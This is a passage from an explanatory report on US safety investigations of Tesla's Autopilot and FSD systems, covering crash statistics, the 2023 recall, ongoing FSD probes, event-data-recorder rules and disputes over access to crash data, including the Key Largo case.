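The engineering analysis lasted almost two years. NHTSA sent questions to Tesla and to other makers of Level 2 systems, tested the cars, and reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before. It published the results in April 2024 in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

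NHTSA reviewed the 956 crashes in two batches, with better evidence for the first. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators used camera video, the cars' logs and event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash. The other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, came from the crash reports that Tesla has to file under the Standing General Order. For these, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA says the two batches led to similar conclusions.

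| How NHTSA sorted the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have cancelled Autosteer by accident, leaving the cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta (an earlier name for FSD) was on | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
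| Excluded: NHTSA couldn't tell what happened | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the 956 crashes, about two in five, including more than half of the 29 fatal ones, so neither total is a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. Its case against Autopilot rests mostly on the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries in these crashes, but in its table all 49 belong to the older batch, and it lists no injuries for the newer one, so the true number of injuries is probably higher.

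For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view:

- ten seconds or more in 19 crashes
- five to ten seconds in 40
- two to five seconds in 42
- less than two seconds in 8

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. But among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

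One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia. A Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time. The crash was nearly the same as the one in Williston seven years and many software versions earlier. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child who had just got off a school bus. NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided that crash too, or at least made the impact less severe.

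In the crashes where the cruise control stayed on, the driver had apparently nudged the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realizing it. The car still felt as though it was driving itself, but Autosteer was no longer keeping it in its lane. NHTSA found 55 of these crashes in the older batch, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the accidental override. Engineers call this "mode confusion" because the driver is wrong about which functions are on.

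NHTSA's analysis is good evidence about how people crash with Autopilot on, but it can't show whether they crash more often than they would without it. NHTSA looked only at crashes, so the data leave out drivers who saw a hazard such as a fire truck and braked in time. It also didn't compare the drivers who crashed with drivers steering for themselves, who also hit things they could have seen. It didn't calculate a crash rate because gaps in the data that Tesla's cars send to the company left it unsure how many Autopilot crashes there had been.

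### The comparison with other makers

NHTSA had the same difficulty comparing Tesla with its competitors. Tesla learns of many crashes automatically from its cars, while most of the other makers NHTSA asked mainly wait for customers to file claims, so a simple count of crash reports would make Tesla look worse than it is. The agency says it looked at both report counts and the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

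The regulator also compared car makers' designs. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that places few limits on its use. Either feature alone might be tolerable. Strict monitoring would catch an inattentive driver even in a permissive system, and restricting a lightly monitored system to freeways would at least keep that driver away from crossing trucks.

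When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. In the other Level 2 cars that NHTSA tested, lane centering paused while the driver steered and then resumed on its own. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response taught drivers to leave the wheel alone, even though a Level 2 system needs them to stay involved in the steering.

The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", saying it suggests that the driver isn't in control. It noted that other makers use words like "assist", "sense" and "team". The argument is plausible, but the agency cited no measurements of what drivers believe.

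### Can a driver's misuse be a defect in the car?

Tesla says that Autopilot doesn't make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver who has hands on the wheel and is ready to take over, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The company has given much the same answer for years. The manual gives the same instruction, and the car displays reminders. On this view, a driver who stops watching the road has ignored a warning and is at fault for any crash that results.

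NHTSA's own figures support Tesla on this point. If a hazard was in plain sight for five seconds, the driver could have avoided it, and a Level 2 system leaves the driver responsible for doing so.

The agency had set out its reply in 2022, when it upgraded the case, writing that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design makes that misuse foreseeable. The reasoning is roughly that a Level 2 system can't drive safely by itself, so the driver's supervision is as much a part of it as the cameras are. The maker therefore has to design for how people actually supervise, including in ways it never intended. By this reasoning, if drivers' inattention was foreseeable and the design does little to prevent it, the car is defective even if the driver is also at fault.

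This idea is much older than driver assistance. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled on General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels had broken. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks, but the court held that failures caused by owner abuse count toward a safety defect unless the abuse was gross or unforeseeable.

"Misuse" may also be the wrong word for what these drivers did. NHTSA found that they crashed while satisfying Tesla's own test of engagement. A driver who holds the wheel whenever the car checks, and gets no warning, hasn't ignored one. Tesla can fairly answer that its manual tells drivers to watch the road, not merely to hold the wheel. The dispute is therefore partly over whether the manual's instruction matters more than the one the car enforces. NHTSA gave more weight to the enforced one, which seems right because drivers meet it on every trip and learn from it how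 inattentive they can be without getting a warning.

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, without a formal order from NHTSA, which had been raising its concerns in a series of meetings since October 16. Tesla's filing conceded only that Autopilot's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to keep drivers from misusing it. NHTSA went further when it closed its engineering analysis in April 2024, saying that Autopilot's controls and warnings "were insufficient", in certain circumstances, for a system that needs constant supervision. It said this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role.

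The defect, in short, is that Autopilot let drivers stop supervising it. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA described it as a failure to see trucks.

### What the recall changed

Recall 23V-838 covered every Tesla in the US with any version of Autopilot, a total of 2,031,220 vehicles from model years 2012 to 2024. The recall targeted a defective system for making sure drivers pay attention, according to the Associated Press's *Why Tesla Autopilot is being recalled* (2023). The remedy was a five-part software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the parts and the problems they were meant to solve.

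| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that Autosteer has gone off and the cruise control has stayed on | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, steering by hand cancels both functions and the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs off the highway |
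| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after the driver turns it on |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the center screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Since 2017, the NTSB had been asking Tesla to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla did not do this, but it added more driver alerts near intersections. Those alerts may not help much on roads like those in Williston, Delray Beach and Warrenton, where a truck was crossing the highway and the Tesla driver may have had no light or stop sign to trigger them.

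The closer monitoring after a driver turns on Autosteer is the change most relevant to Jeremy Banner, who died in Delray Beach about ten seconds after turning it on. It is unclear whether the monitoring would have reacted in time.

Most cars got the update quickly because it came over the air. Tesla's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) show 1,821,966 remedied cars in the first quarterly report, on May 1, 2024, and 2,007,492 by January 2026, or nearly 99 percent of those recalled. Few recalls that require a workshop visit reach that share. But a car presumably counts as remedied once it has the software, and the fix for mode confusion has no effect until the owner turns it on in a menu.

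### Why NHTSA opened a second case

On April 25, 2024, the date on its crash analysis, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It explained why in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and, in more detail, in its May 6 information request to Tesla.

The agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental override of Autosteer, so all three main crash types from the earlier case were still happening. None of the 20 had led to a reported injury or death.

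Twenty crashes among two million cars in a few months are weak evidence about whether the recall worked. No one expected the update to prevent every crash, and we can't tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the recall. NHTSA evidently recognized this, because it demanded weekly mileage figures from Tesla for cars with and without the remedy, as well as the number of hands-on-wheel warnings the cars had given.

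Stronger evidence comes from the agency's own tests, in which engineers at its research center compared the warnings in cars with and without the recall update, covering the cabin camera in the updated cars. They found no identifiable difference in when the warnings began. This result is preliminary and applies only when the camera is blocked, but it suggests that a driver who covers the camera with tape gets the first warning at about the same time as before the recall.

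NHTSA had other objections:

- The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it off again, even while driving.
- Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows engagement, so the remedy NHTSA had in mind might not be the one in the cars.
- Tesla had released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes, both of which NHTSA had raised with it before the recall. The agency wanted to know why these weren't part of the recall.

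Unlike an ordinary update, a recall obliges the maker to notify owners and report its progress to the regulator. The maker can also change an ordinary update later without explaining the change to anyone.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of automated driving, took the letter as proof that the recall had done little and that Tesla had meant the recall to pacify the regulator, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The letter supports his first claim, at least for cars with a covered camera, but Tesla's motives are harder to infer from it.

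### Where the recall query stands

Tesla's answers to NHTSA would probably answer much of this question, but the public can't read the first set. Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole response it submitted on July 1, 2024 (*Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, NHTSA, 2024). NHTSA gave Tesla until August 28, 2024, to submit the rest (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, NHTSA, 2024).

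The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. NHTSA doesn't seem to have published a closing document, and CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* still described Autopilot as under investigation in October 2025. So NHTSA hasn't said whether the recall fixed the defect. The published evidence suggests it didn't fully do so, but all of it dates from the first few months after the update.

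Fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on have continued. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* on a 2024 Model Y that left Interstate 35 in Missouri. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on three more they found in federal filings. The public sees these filings only in redacted form. They show that a system was on, but not that it caused the crash or that better monitoring would have prevented it.

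Tesla has since dropped Autosteer from most new cars in North America, so whether the recall worked now matters mainly for the roughly two million recalled cars, which people will be driving for years.

### What outside testers found

The best-known independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In March 2024 it published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. Its criteria included whether a system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, escalates its alerts quickly, and does not work for a driver without a seat belt.

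It rated 14 systems, and 11 of them, including Autopilot, FSD and Ford's BlueCruise, got the lowest grade, "poor". Only Lexus's Teammate reached "acceptable", and none reached "good". The Tesla software was a 2023 version from before the recall, so the ratings don't show whether the recall helped.

If eleven of fourteen systems have poor safeguards, weak monitoring was normal for the industry, which seems to conflict with NHTSA's description of Tesla as an outlier. Both can be true because NHTSA objected to Tesla's combination of weak monitoring with a system that did more, or worked in more places, than other makers' systems. Even so, the weak monitoring elsewhere is a reason not to treat the defect as peculiar to Tesla. Any maker that expands what its Level 2 system can do without improving its monitoring could end up with the same defect.

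### FSD's first big recall

NHTSA's recall query does not cover FSD, which the agency excluded from its definition of the system under review when it wrote to Tesla. FSD has had its own recall and is now the subject of two open investigations.

In February 2023, ten months before the Autopilot recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. At an intersection, the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, or enter on a yellow light without due caution. It could also respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit. As in the later recall, Tesla's fix was a software update.

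This defect was different from Autopilot's. FSD controls when the car crosses an intersection, which Autosteer doesn't, and the recall was about FSD handling this badly and had little to do with the driver's attention.

### FSD in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-031, of FSD's performance in poor visibility. The case began with four crashes and had grown to nine, one of them fatal, by March 18, 2026, when the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26-002. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

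In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog or dust that would block a camera's view. To compensate for losing it, Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system.

The agency suspects that this software doesn't work properly. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency has reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

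Tesla began work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also noted Tesla's public claim that direct photon counting, a technique that uses raw data from the camera sensor, eliminates the effect of glare. If that's true for the cars on the road, it would address a large part of the complaint, but not the part about fog and dust. NHTSA has requested the test results.

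NHTSA set out these requests on July 2, 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for every email, test record and meeting note connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. The title is suggestive, but it may be a joke, and NHTSA didn't describe the document's contents.

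The FSD crashes end the same way as the Autopilot crashes, with the car driving into something the system hasn't registered and nobody braking, but NHTSA thinks the cause is different. In the Autopilot case, the driver wasn't watching and the car failed to detect this. In the FSD case, the agency suspects that drivers may not have known that the system could no longer detect its surroundings properly, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Even a driver who is paying attention needs that information.

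Drivers can see thick fog or a dust cloud for themselves, and it's fair to expect them to slow down or take over. That works less well for glare, because the camera and the driver sit in different places, and the driver may have a good view of the road when the camera doesn't. Even in fog, drivers would have to know how much is too much for the cameras, and a warning is supposed to spare them that guess.

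NHTSA plans to look at six more recent incidents. Tesla had to answer some of NHTSA's questions by mid-August, but the agency gave it until September 23 to answer eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us", according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* explains that if the agency finds a defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would decide whether to force a recall, a stage the Autopilot case never reached.

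### FSD and traffic law

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, PE25-012, after reports that cars using FSD were breaking traffic laws. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reported incidents, none fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The agency wrote in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws".

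Most of the reports describe one of two problems, the first of which is running red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints and a media report of cars failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light or misreading it. It also had six reports of crashes in which a car on FSD entered an intersection against the light and collided with another vehicle. Four of the crashes injured someone. In at least some of them, the car seems to have stopped properly and then set off again while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

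In other incidents, the car turned into the oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs. There were 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of this kind.

A smaller group of reports involves cars going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane meant for going straight. Tesla recalled FSD in 2023 partly to stop cars from going straight in turn-only lanes. The reports are allegations, and the software has changed a great deal since the recall, but if they are accurate, either the fix was incomplete or the fault has returned.

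NHTSA has received more reports since then. By December 3, 2025, when it sent Tesla the questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. It had also widened its definition of the alleged defect to include violations at railroad crossings. Complaints tend to increase once an investigation makes the news, so the cars weren't necessarily getting worse.

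This case challenges Tesla's usual defense more than any of the others. In the Autopilot crashes, the hazard was generally in view for several seconds and the driver did nothing. Here NHTSA is asking whether the driver had a chance to react. Some of the reports describe FSD changing into an oncoming lane with little notice, and some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. Even a fully attentive driver can react too late if the car waits at a red light and then suddenly pulls out. The nearest precedent among the fatal crashes is Mountain View, where Autopilot steered Walter Huang toward a barrier about six seconds before impact, but Huang had probably stopped watching the road, while the drivers in these reports may not have.

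NHTSA repeated in the opening notice that a driver using FSD remains fully responsible, including for obeying traffic law. It wants to establish whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that nobody could supervise it, so it told Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have stepped in.

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but it requested more time, citing the winter holidays among its reasons, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to February 23 for at least one answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a further extension in March. The evaluation has taken fourteen months so far, against a target of about four, and the agency doesn't appear to have closed or upgraded it.

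## What does the car record, and who gets the record?

Tesla holds most of the evidence, so NHTSA had to ask the company whether an attentive driver could have stepped in before each FSD crash. The second-by-second accounts of the Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes also rely on data that Tesla's cars logged. A crash can leave three kinds of record. The event data recorder keeps a few seconds of basic readings, and it is the only one of the three whose contents federal rules specify. The car's computers keep longer logs, and the car sends Tesla a package of video and data.

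### The event data recorder

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set common standards for how accurately these devices record data such as speed, braking and throttle position, how well the data must survive a crash, and how investigators can retrieve it. The rule, known as Part 563, applies only to vehicles whose makers choose to install a recorder. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, estimates that more than 99 percent of vehicles have one.

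The recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory. If the car hits something hard enough, or if an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset goes off, the recorder saves that data to permanent memory. It needs reserve power to do this because the crash may cut off the car's electricity.

Since September 2012, the rule has required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. At 70 mph, a car travels 51 feet between readings. A recorder that kept only those five seconds would have missed Autosteer's turn toward the barrier in Mountain View by less than a second. It would also have missed Jeremy Banner turning on Autopilot in Delray Beach. Investigators know about both only from Tesla's own logs.

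In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to determine how long the recording should be and to change the rule to match. The agency found that a five-second recording often missed the critical maneuvers in crashes at intersections and crashes where a car leaves the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) lengthened the recording to 20 seconds and set the rate at ten readings a second, so the recorder will store about 200 readings of each quantity instead of about ten.

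The new standard was due to apply to vehicles built from September 2027, but car makers and SAE International petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) instead requires a quarter of each maker's vehicles to comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small makers. Suppliers argued that the longer recording may need bigger capacitors for reserve power, which would require new circuit boards and housings. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change takes a little extra memory and minimal new software. NHTSA expects the delay to save the industry between $36 million and $90 million, a small amount when spread over every maker.

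Even 20 seconds of data would show little about how well a driver was supervising the car. Joshua Brown, who died in Williston, had barely touched the wheel for 37 minutes. The recorder's basic readings also don't show whether a person or the software was driving. A vehicle technology group within the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for a separate storage system that records this, but the agency's 2026 rule dealt with the timetable.

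### How the crash package reaches Tesla

Tesla's cars record much more than Part 563 requires. The media control unit, the computer behind the center screen, holds call logs, locations and speeds. The Autopilot computer, above the glovebox, holds camera video and a record of what the software detected and did. Tesla calls the package of Autopilot data from a crash a "snapshot". Its engineers can turn a snapshot into an "augmented" video, which shows the objects the software had identified and the path it planned to take, marked on the camera footage.

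The description of the process below comes mostly from Tesla's account of its own system, as set out in *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in the Key Largo case.

| Step | What normally happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | An airbag or similar device fires | In a lighter crash nothing fires, and usually the car sends nothing |
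| 2. Packing | The car's computer gathers the data into one file and compresses it | The crash or a fire destroys the computer first |
| 3. Sending | The car transmits the file over the mobile network | There is no signal, or the crash has broken the antenna |
| 4. Receipt | Tesla's server confirms that the file has arrived, and the car marks its own copy for deletion | Anyone who later examines the car may find no usable copy |
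| 5. Filing | Tesla's system unpacks the file, indexes it and spreads the contents across its servers | Staff can't find the file, or someone deletes it |

The fourth step affects outsiders most. Until then, the evidence is in the wreck, where police can seize it, but afterward Tesla has the only copy that anyone can easily read.

NHTSA concluded in the documents closing its Autopilot investigation that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, and that this is true "even for severe crashes". It had found crashes with Autopilot on for which Tesla received no data from the car. Apart from lost connections, this is mainly because Tesla largely receives data only when a small explosive charge has gone off in an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the hood mechanism that protects pedestrians. In 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police reported.

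The 18 percent figure covers vehicles of all makes and counts only airbag deployments, so it isn't the share of its own crashes that Tesla learns about. That share would be raised by seat-belt tensioners, which can fire when airbags don't, and by the high speed of many Autopilot crashes. Broken antennas and dead zones would lower it. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the true share, and Tesla can't count crashes it never learned about. A light crash may still leave a record in the event data recorder, but someone has to go to the car to read it.

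Data can also reach Tesla some time before Tesla passes it on. NHTSA opened an audit into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed.

### Who may obtain the data

The answer depends on which record someone wants and where it is.

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorization to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and safety research. But the Act protects data in the recorder, and gives owners no obvious claim to the Autopilot data on Tesla's servers. What Tesla may do with that data depends largely on the terms customers accept.

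Police can get a warrant for the car and its parts, and a warrant or subpoena for data that the maker holds. But having the parts may not help much. Kushner (2026) reports in *Paint It Black* that Tesla stored crash data in a format only Tesla could decode, so investigators depended on the company to read a computer they already had.

NHTSA is in the strongest position to get the record. The Safety Act, the main federal law on vehicle defects, lets it demand answers from a maker. NHTSA (2022) used an ordinary information request to get updated data when it upgraded its Autopilot investigation. A year later it sent Tesla a special order about a change that relaxed the checks on drivers. The order required a full response by August 25, 2023 (NHTSA). But the agency can only ask about crashes it knows of.

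The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but it usually works through its "party system", in which it invites the car maker to join an investigation and lend engineers who know the product. In return, the car maker agrees not to publish information from the investigation on its own.

People who sue a maker can demand data through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In federal court, Rule 37 lets a judge punish a party that disobeys a discovery order, with penalties ranging from paying the other side's costs to losing the case. But to request data, a plaintiff has to know or suspect that it exists.

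### Tesla's break with the NTSB

For less than three weeks, Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation of the crash that killed Walter Huang in Mountain View on March 23, 2018.

Bloomberg's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reports that Tesla wrote in a blog post on March 27 that it hadn't yet been able to retrieve the car's logs. Three days later Tesla published some of the data, which showed that Autopilot had been on, that the car had warned Huang earlier in the drive, and that it had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before impact. The NTSB said it was unhappy with the release. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that Tesla releases crash data affecting public safety immediately and that doing otherwise would be unsafe.

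On April 6 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Musk to explain the rules for parties to its investigation. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party, according to Sumwalt's letter to Musk (NTSB (2018)). Four days later Tesla issued a statement arguing that the crash could only have happened if Huang wasn't paying attention. Sumwalt called the statement incomplete and speculative, and on April 11 he told Musk that the board had revoked Tesla's party status.

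Tesla said it withdrew because it could not accept an agreement that stopped it from releasing information for over a year. It accused the NTSB of leaking partial information to the media while preventing Tesla from "telling all the facts". Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal.

The letter makes the NTSB's version more convincing, since Musk had asked to stay in only five days before. Tesla's complaint about delay has some merit, because the final report took almost two years. But Tesla's public statements also illustrate the problem the rule is meant to prevent. The six-second figure was accurate, and the NTSB later found nearly the same one. In the passages that Bloomberg quotes, though, which were public by April 2018, Tesla described what the driver failed to do but didn't mention that Autosteer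 had turned the car toward the barrier or that the cruise control had then sped it up.

Tesla remained a party to the NTSB's investigation of the Culver City fire truck crash.

### The missing file from Key Largo

In April 2019, George McGee's Model S killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. For more than five years afterward, Tesla had the most useful record of the crash on its servers while police and then the plaintiffs went without it.

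The car sent the package within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), an account of the trial testimony that is strongly critical of Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla's system automatically confirmed receipt and that the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

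**What Tesla told the police.** Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol had taken the Autopilot computer and the media control unit out of the wreck. That May, he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer told him to write a letter instead and what to put in it. Tesla gave him call logs, an owner's manual and a video from the forward-facing camera, but not the package. Electrek infers from what Riso received that the lawyer worded the request to leave the package out.

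On June 19 Riso took the two computers to a Tesla service center, at a meeting the company had arranged. The technician had no training in forensic data recovery and had never tried to extract data from an Autopilot computer. Riso testified that the technician told him the file was corrupted. The technician later swore that he hadn't powered up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after it found evidence that the computer had been transmitting data that day. Powering it up could have destroyed data, because a computer may update its software when it starts and can overwrite files marked for deletion. Riso closed his case without the package and, in his final report, thanked the lawyer for his help.

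**What Tesla told the plaintiffs.** In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found the forward-facing video and some logs, but told them it had no snapshot and so couldn't make the augmented video. In May 2024 it repeated to the court that it had no more data. Kushner reports that as late as November 2024, Tesla's outside lawyer wrote that the data the car had transmitted did not include a snapshot.

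By then the plaintiffs had another way to look for it, because in August 2024 they had obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them in storage. They hired a specialist known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking apart Autopilot computers. Tesla proposed powering the computer on to see what was there, but he objected because that could destroy the file. After a joint inspection in October, the experts made an exact copy of the memory chip and worked from the copy. In a Starbucks near Miami airport, greentheonly found the data marked for deletion within minutes, along with the message confirming that Tesla had received it.

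The augmented video shows the software identifying a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked Chevrolet Tahoe. At 62 mph, the car covers 170 feet in a little under two seconds. The plaintiffs also said that two minutes of radar data showed that the car detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds at that speed.

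Both sides thought the recording helped them. The plaintiffs thought it proved that the car had detected the danger and done nothing useful about it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) treats as undisputed that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning about them and never applied its emergency brakes. Electrek reported no record of an alert to take over, but according to the order, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. That was probably too late to help the driver, who was reaching for his phone on the floor.

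Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the file was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee had time to react. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had also recorded how he used Autopilot. In three months of ownership, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, including once on the trip that ended in the crash. He had often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla can use this record as proof that he ignored warnings, but it also lets the plaintiffs argue that Tesla knew what he was doing and let him carry on.

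The file didn't settle everything. The two sides still disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking.

Tesla admitted it had held the data all along, and called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its system normally files a package under one ID number for the Autopilot computer and another for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both, found neither, and concluded the car had never sent the package. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy".

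Testimony from David Shoemaker, a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team, makes that conclusion harder to accept. He said that Tesla receives either the whole package or nothing. The single video that Tesla gave the police should therefore have been a strong hint that the rest had arrived too. Shoemaker thought someone at Tesla had most likely deleted the package, probably by accident while deleting a large batch of files. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reported that jurors also saw a Tesla engineer unable to explain how the data had been deleted or moved. Deletion is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the file was on its servers throughout. Perhaps only the index entries were deleted, but no one has established that.

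The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial on whether Autopilot was defective. She refused in April 2025. She wasn't persuaded that Tesla had "willfully withheld information", and by then the plaintiffs had the data and three months left to prepare. But she found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate and produce the data in time, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the file.

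Electrek's headline says Tesla lied, which goes further than Judge Bloom did. Tesla (2025) went too far the other way, writing in its motion for a new trial that the court had found there was "no coverup". Bloom found too little evidence of intent but did not rule it out. On the evidence so far, carelessness explains the failed searches about as well as concealment does. The technician's false declaration is more troubling, though he said he hadn't read it carefully.

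Tesla also argued that hearing about the missing file had prejudiced the jury. In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to the $243 million verdict, Insurance Journal reported, and Tesla has appealed.

In a lawsuit over a 2021 crash near Houston, in which a Model X on Autopilot injured five police officers, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged in a filing that Tesla had probably deleted the Autopilot data. They later told Business Insider that Tesla hadn't, and the magazine corrected Kushner's article.

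Still, the plaintiffs in Key Largo got the package only because the police had kept the computer for five years and an outsider knew how to read it. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could no longer extract the file from a newly crashed car.

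## What must a car maker report after a crash, and do the makers comply?

NHTSA can't demand data about a crash it hasn't heard of. The agency says that before 2021, prompt reporting of crashes involving driver assistance was limited and varied by maker. In June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 under a part of the Safety Act that lets it require "any person to file reports".

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. There are 106, including car makers, suppliers of automation software and operators of driverless fleets, according to NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Drivers and independent dealers don't have to report anything. NHTSA has amended the order three times. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June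 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028.

### What makes a crash reportable

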